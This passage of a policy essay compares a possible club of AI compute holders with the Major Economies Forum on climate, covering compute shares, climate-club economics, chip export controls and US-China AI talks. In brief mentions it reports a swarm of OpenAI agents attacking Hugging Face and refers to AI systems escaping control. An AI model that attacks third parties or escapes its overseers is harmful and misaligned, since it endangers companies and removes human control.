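| Ambitious European policy | about 60% | 13–14% | 15% | about 11% | 2.4–2.5 |

The second row counts Europe as one holder. It is more a policy target than a prediction, because the scenario presents a larger European share as desirable. Even if Europe tripled its share, compute would be about three times as concentrated as emissions are now.

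Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Together they equal more than a quarter of the world's capacity at the start of 2026, but only about 2% of the forecast for 2031. If the world builds half as much as expected and the Gulf finishes everything it has announced, the Gulf's share would be 5%. According to Epoch AI's catalogue, American companies will help operate the Emirati campus, so counting by operator would credit much of its capacity to the United States.

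The forecast for China is the least certain. It is in gigawatts, and Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100e. Public announcements are no better a guide. Federal Reserve (2026) staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters to 2030 for lack of information.

How long these shares last depends on how fast the stock of compute grows. Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth in gigawatts will slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Each year's new capacity would then make up a fifth of the total, down from more than half, so a country far behind in 2031 would need much longer to catch up than it would now.

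## How the major emitters' forum worked and who objected to it

The closest precedent for a club of compute holders is the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate, whose members produced about 80% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They met for years and launched several voluntary initiatives, but never agreed on binding cuts.

### How the United States assembled the forum

President George W. Bush, who had rejected the UN's Kyoto Protocol in 2001, announced the first Major Economies Meeting in May 2007. Officials from seventeen economies met in Washington that September, and their leaders met during the G8 summit in Japan the following July. President Barack Obama renamed the group and relaunched it in March 2009, hoping it would help the UN climate conference in Copenhagen succeed that December.

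The US government decided whom to invite. The White House's *President Obama Announces Launch of the Major Economies Forum* (2009) lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, but gives no criteria for membership. Kirton's *Promising Prospects for President Biden's 2021 Climate Summit* (2021) notes that every country on the list belonged to the G20. The only G20 countries missing were Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Argentina. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had their own seats and were also represented by the EU's, so the seventeen seats covered thirteen separate emitters.

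The members met behind closed doors to discuss emission cuts, finance, technology, and how to verify each other's promises. In *Major Economies Forum*, an April 2009 email that the State Department released six years later, the US climate envoy Todd Stern (2015) told colleagues that the first session had been "very candid" and had built trust. He had helped organise the meeting and wrote the email the night it ended, so the email is better evidence of the mood in the room than of any result.

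From the start, the members refused to let the group replace the UN talks. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Chairman's Summary* (2007), all of them stressed the UNFCCC's central role at the 2007 meeting. They also shared an understanding that any long-term emissions goal would be "aspirational" and that nobody should use it to divide up the burden.

### What the members agreed

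Kirton counts thirty commitments in the leaders' 2008 declaration, most of them promises to cooperate, continue existing work or consider further steps. Developed members promised national targets without saying how large they would be. Developing members promised to let their emissions grow more slowly than they otherwise would have.

The 2009 declaration had nine commitments. The leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C, and said they would work towards a global goal for 2050. A day earlier, the G8 countries had endorsed halving world emissions by that year, but the larger group did not adopt a number. The only numerical target the leaders set for their own governments was to double public investment in clean-energy research by 2015. In November 2015 twenty countries, most of them forum members, launched Mission Innovation and promised to double the same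 kind of spending over five years, which suggests that the original promise had achieved little.

Researchers at the University of Toronto have checked whether governments kept these commitments, but only for two of the thirty from 2008 and none from 2009. Average compliance on those two was 67% overall and 50% for the United States, but two commitments are far too few to judge the whole record.

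The forum kept meeting until the Paris Agreement. The French foreign minister, who was to preside over the Paris conference, joined the opening of an April 2015 session in Washington, according to Scoop's *U.S. To Host Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate*. The forum then lapsed for four years under President Donald Trump, until President Joe Biden revived it in 2021.

Biden used the meetings mainly to recruit supporters for voluntary initiatives. The best known is the Global Methane Pledge, begun by the United States and the EU in 2021. Its signatories aim to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. The target is collective, so no country has to make any particular cut. According to the White House (2021), the early supporters included forum members Argentina, the EU, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as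 two non-members, Ghana and Iraq. Together they produced just over a fifth of the world's methane. China, India and Russia sent representatives to the September 2021 meeting but did not join the pledge.

In June 2022 the United States and the EU added an Energy Pathway to the Methane Pledge, according to IISD (2022), a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations. The other founding members were Argentina, Canada, Egypt, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and Norway. The pathway's supporters urge countries to stop routine flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil wells, by 2030.

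Governments announced further initiatives in 2022 and 2023 on electric cars, shipping, fertiliser, forests and finance for methane cuts. The IISD reports on the two meetings list the supporters of nine such initiatives, including the Pathway. China and India attended both meetings but are on none of the lists.

The absence of China, India and Russia reduced the coverage of anything the other members agreed. At current shares, the forum accounts for 80% of global emissions with those three countries and about 38% without them.

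### After 2023

The forum does not seem to have met after the online leaders' meeting of April 2023 that IISD (2023) describes, although no government has formally closed it. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the United States from global climate agreements. France kept climate change off the agenda of a G7 environment meeting this year to avoid a dispute with Washington, according to Prothom Alo's *Climate scrubbed from G7 meeting to appease US, host France says*.

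Other informal groups still meet. Canada, the EU and China created the Ministerial on Climate Action in 2017, when the forum lapsed. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Minister Dabrusin drives climate action, clean growth, and economic competitiveness* (2026) reports that the ministerial held its tenth meeting in June 2026. Germany has hosted the Petersberg Climate Dialogue every year since 2010, and Down To Earth's *17th Petersberg Climate Dialogue attempts to reaffirm multilateral climate action* (2026) reports that more than 30 countries attended in April.

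The forum was fragile because it depended on the United States. Dialogue Earth's *How the Major Economies Forum facilitates ambitious climate action* (2022) warned that the forum would stay relevant only if other members began to strike deals there, since American leadership had already receded once under Trump. A group whose members take turns as host is less vulnerable to an election in one country.

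### Which results the forum can take credit for

Dialogue Earth, which views the forum favourably, credits it with helping several later agreements. In almost every case, a larger body made the decision.

| Result | The forum's contribution | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C limit | Leaders endorsed it in July 2009 | UNFCCC parties, in 2010 |
| Clean Energy Ministerial, 2010 | Grew out of the forum's technology partnership | The participating energy ministries |
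| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Early contacts between the US and China, India and Brazil | UNFCCC parties |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 (refrigerant gases) | Early discussions among the main countries | Parties to the Montreal Protocol |
| Aviation offsetting scheme, 2016 | The same | The UN's aviation agency |
| Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | A meeting at which to recruit supporters | Any government that wished to join |

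The claim about the 2°C limit is the easiest to check, because the wording of the 2009 declaration reappears almost unchanged in the Copenhagen Accord five months later. The EU had promoted the limit since the 1990s, so the forum's contribution was to get China, India and the United States to endorse it.

The forum plausibly contributed to the Paris Agreement, but its contribution is harder to measure. Dialogue Earth cites a former American negotiator, Daniel Reifsnyder, who valued the forum's frank high-level conversations. It also says the forum let Stern meet his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, before their governments had a separate channel. The two countries announced their emissions targets together in November 2014, which made agreement in Paris much easier. But they negotiated that announcement between themselves, and since both wanted a deal, they could probably have found another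 place to talk.

The Kigali Amendment is the only result in the table that binds countries to specific cuts. Nearly 200 parties negotiated it under the Montreal Protocol, a universal treaty with a fund for poorer countries and trade restrictions on countries that stay out. The forum may have sped up the talks, but it did not provide the money or the legal force.

### Why 80% coverage did not produce binding cuts

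The members produced a large share of global emissions, so they could have made most of the necessary cuts. But they disagreed about who should pay for them, as they already had in the UN talks.

The United States could not have accepted the terms that China and India wanted. The US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and in 1997 it voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also committing developing countries. China and India, two of the forum's most important members, held that the countries responsible for most past emissions should act first, a principle stated in the UNFCCC, so they would not accept a treaty that satisfied the Senate.

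Domestic politics also weakened the position of the United States, the forum's host. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. *Major Economies Forum* (Hsu, 2010), a report on the April 2010 meeting, describes the US offer as a non-binding 17% cut from 2005 levels by 2020, less than many developing countries demanded. Kirton blames a divided Congress for the forum's failure to fulfil its promise at Copenhagen and Paris. Congressional division explains why the United States offered so little, but not why China and India would have refused binding limits anyway.

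The forum also had no fund, trade preferences or penalties, so members gained nothing extra by cutting emissions themselves instead of leaving the cuts to others.

### The case for small groups

Naím's "magic number", the fewest countries that could have the largest effect on a problem, varies by issue. He put it at about twenty for climate change, because the twenty largest polluters produced 75% of emissions, and at nineteen for HIV/AIDS, because nearly two-thirds of the deaths were in nineteen countries. He wanted other countries to be able to join later if they accepted the first members' rules.

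His number measures coverage but doesn't account for whether the countries want the same thing. The forum had roughly the number of countries he proposed for climate change, so its discouraging record is a fairly direct test of his idea.

The political scientist David Victor described more fully what a small group should do in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He argued that the UN talks had failed partly because governments negotiated over emission levels. Emissions depend on economic growth, fuel prices and the weather, none of which a government fully controls, so a cautious government promises only what would happen anyway. Governments can promise policies, such as a carbon tax or a standard for power stations, with much more confidence.

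Victor proposed that a few large emitters exchange packages of policies, with each package depending on what the others offered. Reluctant countries would join through individually negotiated deals, as countries do when they enter the World Trade Organization. India, for example, might offer more efficient power stations, which it wants anyway, in return for technology and finance. These deals can be slow. China took fifteen years to negotiate its entry into the world trade system.

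The Paris Agreement follows some of Victor's advice, because each country writes its own pledge without having to agree on how to divide a global total. But its parties made their pledges in a universal forum, and they do not make them conditional on one another's in the way he proposed.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus went further in *Climate Clubs* (2015), arguing that voluntary agreements of any size fail because of the temptation that Olson described, to let others contribute. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $100 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 10% of it. That country gains from cuts that cost up to $10 a tonne, and has no selfish reason to go further. If every country acts this way, and its share of the damage matches its share of emissions, the average effort is

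average carbon price without cooperation = worldwide damage per tonne × sum of squared shares

The sum of countries' squared shares of emissions is about 0.12, so countries acting alone would behave as if a tonne that does $100 of damage did only about $12. The sum for compute is at least 0.53, which would raise the $12 to more than $50. A country with most of the compute would therefore have a much stronger reason to act alone, but only if it also suffered most of the harm.

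In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can impose through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product, which would be complicated to calculate and too small to persuade many countries to join.

A government deciding whether to join compares the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of the tariff. The table shows both costs for an invented country that emits a billion tonnes of CO2 a year and exports $200 billion of goods to club members. A higher carbon price leads to deeper cuts. Because the cheapest tonnes cost almost nothing to cut and the most expensive cost the full carbon price, the total cost is about half the carbon price times the number of tonnes cut.

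| Carbon price per tonne | Tonnes cut | Yearly cost of joining | Tariff that makes joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 100 million | $1.25 billion | above 0.6% |
| $50 | 200 million | $5 billion | above 2.5% |
| $100 | 400 million | $20 billion | above 10% |

Doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost, so the tariff has to rise much faster than the price. The example assumes that the country's exporters bear the whole tariff, and it ignores the country's own benefit from less warming.

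Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of fifteen regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club did better than countries acting alone, because members gained by leaving. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff attracted few.

Nordhaus assumed in his model that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own. A uniform tariff would violate WTO rules, which he wanted governments to amend. The tariff works only if the first members buy a large share of other countries' exports, so a club without at least two of the United States, the EU and China would probably have little leverage.

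Governments have borrowed parts of Nordhaus's idea but have not built the club he proposed. The G7 countries established a Climate Club in 2022, but its members discuss industrial emissions and charge outsiders nothing. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a levy to imports of goods such as steel and cement based on their carbon content, the kind of tariff that Nordhaus considered too weak.

### The objections to clubs

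In *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016), the political scientist Robert Falkner separates three claims that supporters of clubs often conflate: that small groups bargain more efficiently, that clubs can reserve benefits for their members, and that the great powers would see climate agreements as more legitimate if given a special role.

He is sceptical of the efficiency claim because a smaller group would still disagree over who should pay. The forum's 2008 declaration supports his view, since it had one set of promises for developed members and a weaker set for developing ones, the same division that had held up the UN talks.

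He finds the argument about benefits more promising in theory, but notes that existing clubs provide hardly any benefits. Someone would have to design a benefit large enough to change a major emitter's behaviour, and Nordhaus's tariff shows how aggressive that benefit might have to be.

On legitimacy, Falkner accepts that great powers may take on more responsibility if they have more influence. He thinks clubs should support the UN process because they could not replace it. He sees their main value in dialogue among the major powers, which is close to what the forum did.

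In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), the political theorist Robyn Eckersley objected more strongly to forums like this one. She argued that it is unjust for large emitters to exclude the countries that climate change will hurt most, and that such a group has a strong incentive to be lenient with itself. She accepted small groups in principle and proposed a council inside the UNFCCC that would include the most vulnerable countries.

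The temperature limits give some support to her view. The forum's leaders endorsed 2°C in 2009. Small island states and other vulnerable countries campaigned for 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement commits its parties to pursue efforts towards it. A forum without those countries would probably not have adopted the stricter limit. But the world is still far from making the cuts that limit requires.

China and India objected too, although they had seats in the forum. Hsu reports that after the April 2010 meeting the Chinese negotiator Su Wei described the UN talks as the most legitimate process with the widest participation. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, spoke of a large "trust deficit" among negotiators. Both countries negotiate at the UN as part of a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and the convention puts heavier duties on developed countries. They would have had less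 of both protections in a forum run by the United States.

The Copenhagen conference made the fear of exclusion worse. In the first week a newspaper published a draft agreement, known as the Danish text, that the host government had discussed with a few other countries. Global Energy Monitor's wiki page *Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* traces the draft to the forum's discussions, which is possible but hard to confirm. A group of fewer than thirty leaders produced the final accord, and the conference only "took note" of it because several countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Tuvalu, objected. A year later in Cancún, the UNFCCC parties adopted most of the accord's content.

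Supporters of clubs can cite Cancún as proof that a small group can draft a text that everyone later accepts. They can also argue that universal talks use small groups too, because nearly 200 delegations cannot edit one text together. The critics' best answer is that delegations left out of a small group at the UN can still reject its text, as they did in Copenhagen, while countries outside the forum had no power to reject what it produced.

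Biden tried to make the forum more open. Bangladesh's prime minister attended in 2021 on behalf of a group of vulnerable countries, and in 2022 the guests included Chile, Egypt, Nigeria and Viet Nam. But the host chose whom to invite, and the lists for 2022 and 2023 include no small island state and none of the least developed countries.

### What delegates and other initiatives suggest

Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi asked participants at two UN climate conferences which forums were needed to tackle climate change effectively, and reported the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015. Overall, respondents preferred multilateral, state-led forums. Preferences differed sharply between regions, and no clear alternative to the UNFCCC emerged.

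The survey is reasonable evidence that a club would struggle to gain acceptance among climate negotiators. It is weaker evidence about which forum works best, because people who travel to UN conferences are more likely than most to believe in them. The survey also predates the Paris Agreement and both of Trump's withdrawals from it.

In later initiatives, governments rarely combined high coverage with demanding commitments. Forner and Julien Díaz (2023), in *A review of intergovernmental cooperation on the mitigation of climate change*, examined 93 groups of governments that work on emissions from sectors such as energy, industry and transport. They measured each group's coverage by its members' share of the relevant total, such as industrial emissions or forest area.

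| Feature | Share of the 93 initiatives |
|---|---|
| Members cover at least two-thirds of the relevant total | 9% |
| Members cover less than a third | 46% |
| Mainly share knowledge | 68% |
| Have a collective agreement, such as a joint declaration | 26% |
| Commit individual countries to policies or targets | 6% |

Groups that demand more of their members tend to be smaller. In industry, for instance, only a few developed countries have made commitments on buying low-carbon materials, while members of knowledge-sharing groups produce more than half of the sector's emissions. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members promise to stop issuing new drilling concessions, covers a negligible share of the world's oil and gas reserves. The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which mostly shares knowledge about storing CO2 underground, covers 82% of its sector.

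Either kind of group may do very little to cut world emissions. Forner and Julien Díaz found that only about one initiative in ten had proper arrangements for monitoring its members. They used their own judgement to score the design of each initiative, and did not measure whether it had reduced emissions.

Governments frustrated with the UN are still forming groups of willing countries. About 60 governments met in Colombia in April 2026 to discuss phasing out fossil fuels, according to Reuters' *Nations meet to discuss fossil fuel exit* (2026). China, the United States and Saudi Arabia did not attend, and the organisers said they were not negotiating commitments.

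## Whether the compute holders could enforce rules by themselves

The emitters' forum could not make any country comply with its decisions. The United States, the largest compute holder, has more power over AI because it can stop a country or company from buying advanced chips. How useful that power would be depends on the kind of harm a club wants to prevent.

### Harms that add up and harms that one actor can cause

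In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified international problems by how countries' efforts combine. Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort, so a deep cut in one country can make up for a small cut in another. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from there. The last natural case of smallpox, in 1977, was in Somalia, one of the world's poorest countries, so richer countries had good reason to help pay for the campaign there.

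Some AI harms, such as spam, job losses and electricity use, grow with the total amount of AI activity, so high coverage is enough to deal with most of them. Other harms can come from a single developer, for example one whose model helps someone build a biological weapon. For these, the number of capable developers outside the club matters more than coverage.

Suppose n developers can each train a dangerous model, and each has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. If the chances are independent,

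chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten developers and an invented p of 2%, the chance is 18% a year. A club that made eight of them perfectly safe would reduce it to 4%. But if training became so cheap that a hundred outsiders could do it, the chance would be about 87%, even if the club still had four-fifths of the world's compute.

For now, the developers most able to cause serious harm are in the two countries that hold the most compute. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cites a recent attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI can already endanger companies. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a US company, so the United States could have imposed stricter rules on that kind of testing without asking any other government.

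### What the rest of the world could train

The world's stock of AI compute was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the United States and China had 82% of it, other countries had 3.6 million, or eighteen clusters of 200,000 chips, the size of Colossus in early 2025. One such cluster, running for three months at a third of its rated speed, could perform

200,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds × 1/3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

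That is close to outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. On paper, countries outside the club had enough chips to train eighteen models of that size at once.

Frontier runs have grown since then. If they kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a leading run at the end of 2026 would need 8 to 11 of these clusters for three months, and the 3.6 million H100e would be enough for about two runs. The outsiders have also bought more chips, and if their stock grew 2.5-fold during 2026, they could attempt four to six runs.

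But they would have to pool nearly every chip on their territory, and foreign companies control many of those chips. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of compute abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies run nearly half of the data centres outside the United States, measured by investment. If all the compute that Chinese companies rent is in third countries and American companies run half of the rest, only about 1.3 million of the 3.6 million H100e, or six or seven clusters' worth, are beyond the direct influence of the United States or China.

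Those chips are also scattered. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. Secret clusters may exist, but one large enough for a frontier training run would need at least hundreds of megawatts and would be hard to hide. Probably no government outside the United States and China, therefore, could carry out such a run today without help from American companies.

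That conclusion holds for the most advanced models at any given time, but a fixed level of capability takes less compute to reach every year because developers find more efficient training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train at the end of 2026 would take about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. A cluster of 85,000 H100e could do that in three months, and many companies and governments may own one by then.

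To keep a particular capability from outsiders, a club would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Or it could treat the delay as temporary and use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the next generation of models will be able to exploit.

### How quickly other countries catch up

Emissions leakage happens partly because factories move. Data centres can also go elsewhere, and companies care a great deal about opening them quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead their ranking of places to build. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A safety licence that held up construction for a year could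 therefore push new sites abroad unless the host countries required one too.

AI capabilities also spread without chips moving. A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as most leading Chinese companies do. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also copy each other's methods. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

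Distillation is more direct. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new defences have cut this data collection by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them.

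The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American developers 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the 16-fold figure already includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. The institute derived the 13 months from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, and the 6.5 from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments.

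The 13-month lead follows from the growth rates already given. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods make each FLOP worth about 2.8 times as much each year, for a combined growth of about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that is 16 times behind needs 13 months to grow 16-fold. The same calculation gives the lead for other ratios, without accounting for copying.

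| American advantage in compute | Lead |
|---|---|
| 32 to 1 | 16 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 8 to 1 | 10 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| 2 to 1 | 3 months |

Each doubling of the US compute advantage over China adds only about three months to the US lead. Export controls therefore have to deny China a great deal of compute to lengthen the lead much, and the United States could give up half its advantage and lose only about three months. Distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute would.

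Analysts observe a lead of about the same size. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. ChinaTalk adds about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. A lag of this size fits the institute's estimate but does not prove that distillation is the cause. Talented researchers and published methods could also explain part of the catching up.

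Estimates of America's AI lead over China vary widely from month to month. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had caught up with models that were at the American frontier just weeks earlier. Heffernan notes that a later joint American and British assessment found K3 performed significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that China's lag could grow to nine months.

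Copying also means that outsiders may slow down when the members do, which is the reverse of what happens with emissions. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less new material to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to change little. But a complete stop would remove the lead, because Chinese developers would still have their own chips and researchers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's lag does not show how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

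### The states that supply the hardware

AI chips also depend on South Korea and Japan, which, like Taiwan and the Netherlands, have little compute of their own. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory built into the chips, and Japanese companies make many of the tools and materials needed to produce them.

These countries have already shown what a supply restriction can do. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, describes how the Netherlands and Japan have joined the United States in limiting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and has struggled to move beyond an older generation of chips. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 23% of the advanced chips SMIC makes this year will work, compared with more than 90% at TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations,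 an American think tank, calculated that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, it would supply about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

How quickly such a restriction takes effect depends on what the country withholds. A chipmaker that can't buy new lithography machines can keep using its old ones for years, but a country that can't buy new chips falls behind much sooner, because the world's stock of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. A country that held 5% of that stock and could buy no more would have 2% after one year and 0.8% after two.

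The United States can claim authority over many of these products even when they are made entirely abroad, because its foreign direct product rule covers goods that come from American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains how rules issued in December 2024 extended this authority to foreign-made memory and almost all chipmaking tools. Washington could therefore threaten to penalize a Korean or Dutch company even if its government had not joined a club.

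But Taiwanese prosecutors cannot charge smugglers under American law, and Taiwan does not currently treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so they have to rely on other offences. On 12 October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make it a crime to send them to China. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that he linked the change to commitments in this year's trade deal with the United States and would not say when it would take effect.

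Taiwan was willing to help, but as part of a larger bargain. A club that left out the supplier states would have to make such a bargain with each of them, and would depend on their police and customs officers to carry it out. Inviting them to join would be simpler and would give them a reason to accept the lost sales.

### The American rule on rented compute

The United States tried in November 2026 to control compute that was already abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the United States tightened chip exports to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The controls themselves caused this leakage, because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented them in neighbouring countries.

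The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, responded with a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another listed country. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their work.

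BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each one counts for about 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

Such a cluster would need more than four and a half years to repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training, and ChinaTalk notes that it would also cover many data centres that only run finished models.

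The rule covers more than chip sales. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence. The rule gives existing providers 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone uses the compute to train a model for a company in a listed country. Otherwise a foreign contractor could do the training and send the weights to China.

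Chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These restrictions would be similar to the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, except that one government would impose them alone.

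The rule can also hurt allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the rule's exemptions and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, the Remote Access Security Act. A data centre could cite both facts if it challenged the rule in court. BIS now maintains that a rule of October 2023 already prohibited such rentals, which would mean that many companies have been openly breaking it for three years.

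Enforcement could be weak even if the rule survives in court. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce took months to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of supplying compute to Chinese customers. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At the price per H100e in the largest alleged smuggling case, that would be more than 400,000 H100e, twice as much as Colossus had.

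The rule also exempts compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The same chips can train a language model, and an inspector would have to know what software was running to tell the difference. The exemption could cover a large part of what the rule is supposed to stop. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in Johor that Chinese companies seem to use, and 69% of its revenue comes from one customer with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance.

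Using a new model, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100e, about a third of the compute they could use for frontier training. In the model, each additional 10% of this rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay Chinese developers by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. If this relationship is linear, stopping a fifth of the rented compute would delay them by about two months, and stopping all of it by nearly a year. Uncertainty about the rule's reach accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results.

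There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns but before the rule came out. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, relays a Reuters report that Zhipu's next model could slip to early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose companies want the rule relaxed, so they may be exaggerated. DeepSeek and Zhipu have also been adapting their models to Huawei's chips, which the rule cannot easily restrict.

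The United States has shown that one holder can write rules for data centres in other countries and make large companies change their plans, but it has not yet shown that it can make all those companies comply. It used this power against the only other large holder, which is also its most likely partner in a club of two.

### Whether two rivals bargain more easily than seventeen members

Two governments have only one relationship to manage, but each may care more about its position relative to the other than about the benefit of an agreement. The political scientist Duncan Snidal concluded in 1991 that this problem is most serious when there are only two states. If an agreement is worth 10 to each government, and each subtracts its rival's gain, both get zero and neither has a reason to sign. In a larger group, two members that cooperate both gain relative to everyone else.

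The United States and China also have opposite interests in how to write a limit, because any limit on AI development involves a decision about which country leads. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict American companies first, since theirs are the largest, while Chinese companies could keep catching up until they reached it. A freeze on each country's compute would keep the present ratio and leave China permanently behind.

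Rivals have overcome this kind of difficulty before. American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, after years of failed talks on a complete ban. They succeeded by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect the kinds of test the treaty banned without the other's help. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, but the treaty greatly reduced fallout because the largest testers had stopped.

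The record on AI is much shorter. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. As of late October, they had planned another round for November but had no major agreement on safety or the pace of development, according to Heffernan. BIS then issued its rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Two weeks later, Rhodium Group still thought the United States would probably settle on a muddled policy between accommodating China and strict controls.

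The dialogue is a few months old, so its lack of results is weak evidence that the two countries can't agree. Their first step was sensible, because both benefit from hearing quickly about an AI system that has escaped control, whichever country is ahead. But it resembles what the emitters' forum achieved in its first years, when its seventeen members could not agree on binding cuts. The two countries have not yet agreed on binding AI rules either.

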